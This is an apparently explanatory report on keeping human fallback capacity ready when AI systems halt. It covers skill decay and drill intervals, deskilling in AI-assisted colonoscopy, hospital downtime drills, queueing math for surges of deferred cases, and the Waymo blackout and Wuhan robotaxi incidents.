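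In a simulation, people do the work on imaginary patients. *Design and Pilot Study of a High-Fidelity Medical Simulation* (Marsh-Armstrong, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) describes one with four linked intensive care cases, in which clinicians have to manage acute illness during a cyberattack without their usual methods.

Simulations can also test whether people notice a problem. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a German exercise in which 20 intensive care nurses looked after actors while a simulated attack altered the readings on their monitors. Only about 60% recognized that something was wrong with the equipment. A discussion would not have revealed this, because it usually starts with someone announcing the attack.

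Working with the real system off is the most realistic test, but it may give people little practice. During the planned downtime at Severance Hospital in Seoul, 282 people used the emergency prescribing tool, according to *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications*. Staff placed only 22 orders that night, so most of those people can have done little more than log in.

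### How quickly skills fade

Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis is a standard reference on skill decay. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* summarizes it as finding that unused skills fade faster when they depend on thinking or accuracy than when they are mainly physical.

Some of the clearest evidence on how often people need to practise comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), a trial with 167 participants, randomly assigned people to train every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. In each session, they practised on a manikin for two minutes at a time, with coaching and a display of their performance, until they reached an "excellent" standard or had made three attempts. This standard meant that at least 90% of their chest compressions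 had the right depth and speed and let the chest rise fully. The researchers tested everyone after 12 months.

| Training interval | Share who performed excellent CPR at 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly training was clearly better than training at any of the longer intervals, but two in five people who trained monthly still did not meet the standard. The standard was strict, and someone who just missed it might still have performed well enough to save a life.

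The monthly group also had many more sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of how often people practised from the effect of how much they practised. The timing of the test may also have favoured monthly training. If the researchers tested people just before their next session was due, the yearly group had gone a full year without practice and the monthly group only a month. Real emergencies come at random, so on an average day the yearly group would probably do somewhat better than 15%.

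Short, frequent practice also worked in other CPR studies. In *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, another randomized trial, students who practised for six minutes a month maintained or improved their skills over a year. Between the ninth and twelfth months, the comparison group became significantly worse at pressing deeply enough.

Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals, and suggested that six months may be enough. The three-month and six-month groups in the 2019 trial also did about equally well. The studies differ more in how they judged performance, since Silva and colleagues reported average scores (above 94% for overall performance), while the 2019 trial counted people who met a strict standard.

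*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, found no consensus on the best interval between sessions. Most of the studies it covered used monthly or more frequent sessions, and those studies generally showed improvement. According to the review, frequent sessions cost more and can lead many people to drop out, and better performance in a simulation doesn't prove that more patients survive.

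CPR is a short routine that most people hardly ever use, whereas the ten reviewers at the imaginary message service answer difficult messages every day and so practise much of what they would need after a halt. But they get no practice in sorting a queue without the AI, working without its case summaries, or answering routine messages quickly. These tasks depend largely on thinking and accuracy, which Arthur's findings suggest would fade fairly fast.

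### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Casner and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those who relied on automation had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where the plane is and what to do next. A drill that checked only whether pilots could hold the plane steady would have missed most of the problem. A drill at the message service would make the same mistake if it tested whether reviewers can write a good reply but not whether they can find the message that needs one.

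Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. How much they had flown recently predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study was observational, so pilots who flew more may have differed in other ways.

After an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to build manual flying into normal operations and training. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. An organization that encourages unaided work without recording it would have the same problem.

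### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopies in Poland, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to help spot growths, then switched it on for some days and off for others.

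The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of almost 28 years.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would reduce detection, but more of them were men, which would increase it. The researchers still found a fall in detection after adjusting for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. If they hurried in the later period, detection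 could have fallen without any loss of skill.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń's team found it notable that detection fell more in centres that had started with higher rates. We would expect this if some centres had been lucky in their first three months, but such luck wouldn't explain the fall across all four.

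Two other details make simple skill loss a less convincing explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. After the tool arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of the study's examinations without it (648, compared with 734 with AI), and people don't usually forget a skill they have practised for decades and still use every week. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI directing their attention and looked less carefully on the days without it. An eye-tracking study that Zhou cites found that people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used such a tool.

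The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, which is a less well-established measure than adenoma detection.

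| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last periods, but that doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had, on average, about a year and a half between the two periods, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

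Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish study is more relevant to an AI halt, because people would have been using the AI until minutes earlier. If doctors recover after their first 20 unaided examinations, their average over 100 would look reassuring even though the first 20 patients had received worse examinations.

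### What hospital downtime drills have shown

Few studies have tested downtime drills, and those studies mostly measured what happened during the drill. One of the most informative took place at Ulm University Hospital in Germany. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes eight months of preparation followed by a three-hour exercise in May 2022 that simulated the first 72 hours of a ransomware attack. The computer centre, radiology, clinical chemistry, pharmacy and the hospital's emergency command team took part. Only one or two planners in each area knew what to expect.

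The hospital couldn't turn off its network without endangering patients, so the usual shift carried on while a second shift did the same kind of work on paper and disconnected machines. The exercise showed that mobile phone reception was unreliable in parts of the buildings. A planned video conference never happened because too many of the emergency phones had no internet access. The hospital later fixed both problems.

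The preparation seems to have achieved more than the drill, and Pfenninger and colleagues also consider it more important. Only 1.7% of the units examined had a written plan for an IT outage before the preparation, while 86.7% had one afterwards. Pfenninger and colleagues concluded that departments should expect to work at only a quarter to a third of their normal capacity during such an outage. Participants rated the drill's usefulness at 85% but preparedness for an outage at only 34%. The blood bank, which still did most of its work on paper, did best.

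Bae and colleagues describe a different kind of drill, held in July 2024 at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. Sixty staff sat at computers and guided seven imaginary outpatients through a virtual copy of the hospital, using its emergency prescribing system. Every patient got from registration to payment in 25 to 47 minutes, and all the bills were correct. The drill also showed that the prescribing system needed labels to distinguish laboratory, pharmacy and radiology orders.

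The hospital normally has about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, so the drill tested the procedure but not capacity. The same 60 people had taken part in a conventional drill the year before, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the virtual one. The virtual drill took about 70 minutes less than the conventional one, partly because nobody had to walk anywhere. Bae and colleagues think such drills could be held weekly, but they did not test whether that would preserve skills.

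They also cite a Swiss study of hospital pharmacies, where staff completed 69% of the required tasks in one disaster exercise and 84% in a later one, with four months between sessions. Evidently staff improved or the pharmacies fixed their plans, but both results come from exercises, not real disasters. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a small Saudi pilot, recommends frequent drills, for example twice a year. It covered disasters outside the hospital and did not compare drill intervals.

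None of these studies shows whether a later outage went better after a drill. The nearest evidence comes from the intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London, which had tested its plan end to end but still ran into problems that the test had not revealed when a real outage occurred. The test may still have helped, but there was no unit without such a test to compare it with.

Frequent short interruptions can also lead people to underestimate a serious one. In Scantlebury and colleagues' interviews about the three-week pathology outage in England, participants thought the hospital had underestimated the failure partly because IT failures were so common in the health service. People who have practised only for a three-hour outage may likewise wait too long to cancel operations or call in extra staff.

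### Practice that the law requires

American hospitals that take part in Medicare must follow the emergency-preparedness rule of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). ASPR TRACIE's *CMS EP Rule*, a government guide, lists training and testing as one of the rule's four core elements. Hospitals must hold two exercises a year. CMS (2021) encourages them to work with local healthcare coalitions and expects written records of any exercise they run with one, but doesn't specify how much they must participate in them.

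Nuclear power and aviation have stricter rules, which Gan and Gan also describe.

| | Minimum practice | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | Two exercises a year | The hospital |
| US reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Each operator with an active licence |
| US airline pilots | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, in the same type of aircraft | Each pilot |

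A hospital could satisfy its rule for ten years without a particular nurse ever taking part in an exercise. But a pilot who misses the minimum can't fly passengers until they make it up, and a reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before working alone again.

The reactor minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of a full-time job. The reactor is running normally for most of that time, so the shifts keep operators familiar with the plant but give them little practice with emergencies. Operators therefore also rehearse specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and take an annual operating test. The pilots' minimum is much lighter, and three landings show little about how a pilot would handle a failure in mid-flight.

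Gan and Gan point out that such rules count practice and test people at fixed intervals, while an organization needs to know whether people can still do the job unaided until help arrives. The hospital rule is even further from measuring this, because it sets no minimum for any individual.

### Who has been drilled

Staff turnover weakens a yearly drill even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a drill reaches a random 20% of staff each year, and then 20% of staff leave and untrained people replace them. Let x be the share of staff who have ever taken part, counted just before the next drill. In the long run, x stays the same from year to year, so

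x = 0.8 × (x + 0.2 × (1 − x)),

which gives x = 0.16 / 0.36, or about 44%. Only 16% of staff have taken part in the past year, because a fifth of those in the latest drill have already left. If the message service needs eighteen people after a halt and draws them from such a workforce, about three of them will have practised in the past year.

| Who takes part each year | Ever drilled | Drilled in the past year |
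|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 44% | 16% |
| 20%, starting with people who have never been drilled | 80% | 16% |
| A random 20%, plus every new recruit on arrival | 100% | 36% |
| A random 50% | 67% | 40% |
| Everyone | 80% | 80% |

Choosing people who have never taken part nearly doubles the share who know the procedure, at no extra cost, but it doesn't increase the share who have practised recently. Adding a session for every recruit is a good use of time because newcomers are least likely to have worked without the AI, but nearly two-thirds of staff will still have gone a year or more without practising. In real hospitals, drills may also train the wrong people if managers choose day staff because they are easy to release and the halt happens at night.

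### The case for rare drills

A yearly drill is still well worth running because it can expose faults in the plan that would stop even highly skilled staff. Being able to work on paper won't help if the emergency phones can't connect. One team can find such a fault for everyone in an afternoon. At the message service, a yearly two-hour drill for all ten reviewers takes 20 hours of staff time, and it would probably show whether the word list for urgent messages works and who has permission to answer what.

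Written procedures can also make up for some forgetting. In the survey at Severance Hospital, most staff thought they could handle a paper prescription if they had guidelines. For a simple procedure, a clear instruction card next to each computer may help staff more than another drill would.

Drills meant to find faults don't have to be monthly, but new faults appear as phone numbers, software and staff change. It makes sense to repeat a drill after a major change as well as on a fixed date.

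None of this helps much with skills people must perform quickly under pressure. In the CPR trial, only 15% of people who trained once a year met the standard, even though each session included coaching and immediate feedback, which is more than most downtime drills offer.

### Regular work without the AI

The alternative is to make some unaided work part of the ordinary week. Each reviewer at the message service could spend two hours a week answering routine messages with the AI's summaries and drafts hidden. At nine minutes a message, a reviewer would answer about 13 messages a session, or roughly 600 over 46 working weeks, compared with 13 in a yearly two-hour drill. The sessions would take up 5% of a 40-hour week, and reviewers are busy only 60% of the time on an ordinary day, so the service could fit them in without hiring anyone.

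It also needn't disrupt the service, because the AI keeps running for everyone else. Switching a whole system off more often can be disruptive. Jabin reports on Swedish technicians who update central patient monitoring every six months. More frequent updates would be smaller and might reduce the risk of a surprise second restart, but the technicians judged that they would disrupt the departments more overall.

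Patients could get worse replies during the sessions if the AI writes better ones than the reviewers do. The service could limit this by having the AI check each reply before it goes out and show the reviewer any changes it would have made. This would also give reviewers immediate feedback, as people had in the CPR trial. Managers would still be tempted to cut the sessions because, as in Gan and Gan's model, extra skill seems to add little while the AI works well.

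The Polish study suggests that unaided work alone may not be enough. The doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI, far more than 5%, yet detection on those examinations still fell. If this happened because they were looking less carefully, more unaided practice might not have helped, but regular feedback on what they had missed might have.

Working unaided also doesn't give people practice at handling the halt itself. A reviewer who answers routine messages every Tuesday may still not know who declares a stop, where the offline list of urgent words is, or how to find out what the AI left unfinished. The nuclear rules address this by requiring both regular shifts and practice with abnormal events. The message service could do the same with weekly unaided sessions and one or two surprise drills a year.

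### A trial of how often is enough

Gan and Gan propose a study that links records of people's work to repeated tests of how well they perform unaided. Random assignment would make the result more convincing, because people who choose to practise more may be better to begin with. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* offers a useful design. It randomly assigned 475 nursing students to practise daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, but gave every group four sessions, which separates the effect of spacing from that of extra practice.

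A trial for services like the imaginary one could assign reviewers to four groups. Three would get the same total practice, and the fourth would show how much difference regular work makes.

| Group | Practice without the AI | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | One eight-hour day | 8 hours |
| Quarterly | Two hours every three months | 8 hours |
| Monthly | 40 minutes a month | 8 hours |
| Weekly | Two hours a week | About 90 hours |

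In the second year, each reviewer would keep to the same schedule and take one unannounced test. Its date would be random because a halt could come the day after a drill or eleven months later. For two hours, the reviewer would sort and answer copies of real messages without the AI, while colleagues handled the originals. Graders who didn't know which group the reviewer was in would count urgent messages missed, serious mistakes and acceptable replies. They would score the first half-hour separately, since reviewers who start badly and then recover may already have missed an urgent message.

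The researchers would set a passing standard beforehand. If 80% of reviewers passed in one group and 65% in another, the trial would need about 140 people in each of its four groups, or 560 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many would take all the reviewers from 56 message services of this size, so a large health system or a regulator would need to organize the trial.

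If the yearly group did as well as the monthly group, services could keep their annual drill day. If the monthly group did better with the same eight hours of drills, services could improve their fallback just by splitting that day into monthly sessions. If only the weekly group passed often enough, a service that relied on occasional drills would have to add regular unaided work or stop counting those reviewers as its fallback.

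## What happens when many halts arrive at once?

The ten reviewers at the imaginary message service could fall hours behind if too many cases reached them together, even if they were skilled, rested and recently drilled. On an ordinary day they are busy an average of only 60% of the time, which leaves room for extra cases, but when many cases share one cause, they tend to arrive all at once.

### How a queue grows

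Telephone companies have long used a formula called Erlang C to estimate how long callers wait when several operators share one queue. It works for reviewers too. Suppose λ cases arrive each hour, c reviewers are on duty, and each can finish μ cases an hour. Then a = λ/μ is the average number of reviewers that the work keeps busy. The chance that a new case has to wait is

P = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a).

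The mean wait, counting the cases that don't wait at all, is

P / (cμ − λ).

Each of the ten reviewers can finish ten cases an hour. If 60 cases arrive an hour, the load a is 6 and the probability P that a case has to wait is about 0.10, so the mean wait is 0.10 / (100 − 60) hours, or about 9 seconds.

| Deferred cases an hour | Share of time reviewers are busy | Share of cases that wait | Mean wait |
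|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 10% | 9 seconds |
| 80 | 80% | 41% | 74 seconds |
| 90 | 90% | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 99 | 99% | 96% | 58 minutes |

Raising arrivals from 60 to 80 cases an hour adds about a minute to the mean wait, while raising them from 95 to 99 adds 48 minutes. Cases bunch together by chance even on a quiet day, and reviewers can only catch up in time they would otherwise spend idle, of which they have very little at 95 cases an hour.

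The formula assumes that reviewers take cases in order, that nobody gives up waiting, and that reviewers don't slow down as they tire. It also assumes that most cases take less than the average six minutes and a few take much longer. The results are long-run averages. At 95 cases an hour, the queue would need many hours to reach a ten-minute wait, and at 100 or more the wait would keep growing.

Erlang C also assumes that cases arrive independently, which is the assumption most likely to fail in an emergency. Suppose a news report about a drug recall prompts thousands of patients to write in, and the AI is unsure how to answer them. Deferrals jump to 300 an hour for one hour. The reviewers finish 100, leaving a backlog of 200. When deferrals return to 60 an hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only 40 an hour, so clearing it takes five more hours.

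A patient whose message arrives at the end of the surge waits two hours. The 300 people whose messages reach the reviewers over the next five hours also wait, for an hour on average, although most of them have nothing to do with the recall. Their total waiting time equals that of the 300 people in the surge.

Deferrals average 70 an hour over the whole day, and at that rate Erlang C predicts a mean wait of 27 seconds. The real mean would be about 21 minutes, so a manager who planned staffing from daily averages would have no warning of the long waits.

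### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Each request is a small case deferral, and the car waits for the answer.

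Some lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state regulator that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog.

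SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to be a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to go and retrieve the car.

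*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) summarizes city records of how this affected emergency services. One Waymo car blocked the road at the substation fire, and firefighters had to move it. Another stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire, and dispatchers were still on hold with Waymo ten minutes after first calling about it.

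That evening, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The blackout had created a second queue, for people reporting the effects of the first. The city's 911 operators were also handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to Waymo.

Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides but left cars on the street, and many of them presumably had to cross more dark intersections to park or reach a depot. Some of the Waymo facilities they were supposed to return to had also lost power.

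### A rule from a smaller fleet

Waymo explains that it adopted the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Suppose a blackout affects 20 cars, each car sends three requests an hour, and each reply takes 30 seconds. That creates half an hour of work every hour, which one agent can handle. If the blackout affects 800 cars, the same rule creates 20 hours of work every hour. The rule can therefore become unsafe without being changed, if the fleet grows faster than the number of people available to answer.

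Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. This was two months after the blackout, and the figure may already be out of date. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the service was in 15 American cities by August, up from six in February.

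The low number of agents, one for every 43 cars, may not fully explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second check, the total would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 agents with nothing else to do could have finished in under an hour. But the agents also served Waymo's other cities. According to Waymo's letter to a US senator, released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), agents can answer only the types of request they are certified for. Cars may also have sent more than one request at the same intersection, or the requests may have taken much longer than usual.

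Another possibility is that Waymo managed the queue badly, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated shortly after the blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. If a company sorts and assigns requests poorly, delays can grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Images from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the car at the front of a jam is last in the queue for help, answering the cars behind it first achieves nothing, and they may have to request help again.

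Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked more like an "operational management failure" than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. On Waymo's timeline, the suspension might then have come about an hour earlier, if the trouble began with the spike at 5 p.m. It would have come earlier still if Waymo had treated the first dark signals as a warning, but that would have stopped a working service when people needed transport.

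### A different failure in Wuhan

On the night of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Local police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), although the investigation was still under way. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some passengers spent nearly two hours in the cars. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, mentions no injuries.

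San Francisco had many case deferrals at once, while Wuhan had something closer to a system stop. Most of the stalled Waymo cars could still drive and needed only an answer, so more agents or fewer questions would have helped. The Wuhan cars reportedly couldn't move. If a remote agent can't restart a car, someone has to travel to it, which takes much longer than answering a question. Ten crews spending half an hour on each car would need five hours to clear 100 cars, even without traffic delays.

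An operator therefore has to measure at least two fallback capacities, one for answering requests from cars and one for collecting stopped cars. Waymo's 70 agents count only towards the first.

### Work that nobody had agreed to do

In both cities, public employees did part of the work. At a hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, city officials complained that firefighters and police had become "default roadside assistance", according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo apologized for the disruption, and its representatives agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

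Nobody was responsible for counting how often first responders had to move halted cars, so the total is uncertain. Waymo knew of two cases, while SFMTA found records of at least four and thinks the true number is probably much higher. Crews responding to an emergency have more urgent work than filling in forms about robotaxis. Moving a car might take only a few minutes, but it can delay a fire engine or an ambulance when those minutes matter most.

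Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing the taxi companies. A hospital that diverts ambulances similarly passes work to its neighbours, but those hospitals exist to treat patients, while moving taxis is outside a fire department's purpose.

A similar failure had occurred on a smaller scale during an emergency on 8 June 2025. San Francisco dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The mayor had to contact Waymo again six months later.

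People in other cities who might have to deal with stalled cars have little say in advance. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission's staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because another state agency oversees whether the cars are safe on the road. They approved the expansion in August.

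### Four ways to handle a surge

The imaginary message service shows what different remedies can achieve. Suppose again that deferrals jump from 60 an hour to 300 for one hour.

| Response | Largest backlog | Time to clear it after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, no change | 200 | 5 hours |
| Fifteen reviewers on every shift | 150 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Ten more reviewers join after 30 minutes | 150 | About 1 hour 5 minutes |
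| The AI keeps half of the surge's cases | 50 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Four services pool their reviewers, and one has a surge | 80 | 30 minutes |
| Four services pool their reviewers, and all have a surge | 800 | 5 hours |

Spare staff help a great deal, but keeping them permanently is expensive because fifteen reviewers would be busy only 40% of the time on an ordinary day. Calling in ten people for the surge works slightly better and costs less, if someone notices the surge quickly and the ten are available. Waymo has added an automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights, which should help it notice. It said at the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but didn't say how many people it had added. In its letter to the senator, it said it sets staffing levels from forecasts by city, time of day and expected mileage. These forecasts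 can predict routine peaks, such as a busy Saturday evening, but can't predict a surge caused by a substation fire.

A priority queue can protect the people who would suffer most from waiting, though it doesn't shorten the backlog. If 30 of the surge's 300 cases are urgent and reviewers always take those first, an urgent case waits less than a minute on average, while everyone else waits longer. This works only if the service can recognize urgent cases. On the road, a car in front of an ambulance should come first, followed by one that is trapping other cars, but the car's software may not detect either situation. SFCTA reports that Waymo has created a triage system for operational problems. City officials also asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which would supply some of the missing information. At the hearing, the company wouldn't commit to this.

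Sharing help across a region works only if the partners don't have the same emergency. Waymo already pools its agents across cities and moves work between four centres if one fails. This helps in a blackout confined to San Francisco, but a faulty software update could reach every city on the same night. Pooling across cities would also do little to retrieve stranded cars, because a tow truck in Phoenix can't clear a street in San Francisco. Several robotaxi companies in one city could share tow trucks, but an earthquake would probably strand all their cars at once.

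Sending fewer requests is the cheapest remedy and the one Waymo has emphasized most. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Lykouris and Weng's rule for content moderation similarly sends fewer posts to reviewers as the queue grows. But Waymo's cars asked for confirmation because they might be wrong about an intersection, and a blackout makes intersections more dangerous. According to KQED, Waymo said its cars made the 7,000 crossings without incident. That total apparently includes crossings a human had confirmed, so it is weak evidence about how safely the cars cross when they don't ask. Even 7,000 unaided crossings with no crash would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash rate above about one in 2,300.

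This remedy also works only if someone has foreseen the cause. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo cars ran out of charge during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Reducing the number of questions cars send does not help when their batteries are empty, because they need tow trucks.

A fifth option is to reduce the number of cars before the trouble starts. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The company said it had followed the storm in advance and cut the number of cars on the road before pausing at about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The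 Machine Record, a small incident registry. That sounds like an improvement on December, but this option depends on advance warning, which is usually missing in a blackout.

### What California now requires

California has tightened its rules since the blackout. The state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area. The cars then have two minutes to leave, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

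Both limits are easy to check, but a company could meet the first by answering the phone and still leave a car in an ambulance's way, because moving the car may take another person and a truck. The two-minute limit is closer to what matters, but it will be hard to meet in a traffic jam. All 1,593 stops in December lasted at least two minutes.

CDLLife reports that the state's motor vehicle department can now also restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. That could be the most useful power, because the department could tie fleet size to the number of cars a company has shown it can help at once. To do that, it would need figures that companies have been reluctant to release.

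### The missing figures

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had declined to give the regulator its stoppage numbers. Waymo released a few of them three weeks later. At the March hearing, it would not disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or its ratio of remote agents to cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven American companies the office asked refused to say how often their cars need remote help.

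Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's changes are sufficient. For each major disruption, an operator would have to publish:

| Figure | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Requests in each five-minute period, by cause | How large the surge was, and whether cars now ask less |
| Agents on duty who could answer that type of request | How many of the 70 or so could actually help |
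| Time an agent spends on each request | How many requests the team can answer in an hour |
| The longest waits, as well as the average | Whether a good average hides a few very long delays |
| Time, place and length of each stop | Whether cars blocked hospitals, fire stations or bus routes |
| Retrieval crews available, and time taken per car | How long a failure like Wuhan's would last |
| Cars moved by police, firefighters and other outsiders | How much work the operator passed to the public |

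With the first three, anyone could do the calculation. Suppose 800 cars in a blackout each make three requests an hour, and each request takes an agent 45 seconds. Answering them would keep 30 agents constantly busy, so the operator would need somewhat more than 30 to keep waits short. If only 20 agents could answer that type of request, the queue would grow by 800 requests an hour.

The operator would also have to publish how often cars made mistakes at dark signals with and without a human check. Otherwise, it could eliminate its queue and improve its staffing figures by letting cars proceed without one.

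Waymo argues that data on how often its cars need help, and on the ratio of agents to cars, would show competitors how its technology and expansion plans are progressing. That concern is reasonable for routine operations but much weaker for a stop that blocked a public street for half an hour. SFMTA wants the number, length and location of stops made public, and wants companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies, on the road if necessary. A company could give the more sensitive staffing figures to the regulator in confidence and publish the test results, including how many cars asked for help at once and how long the last one waited.
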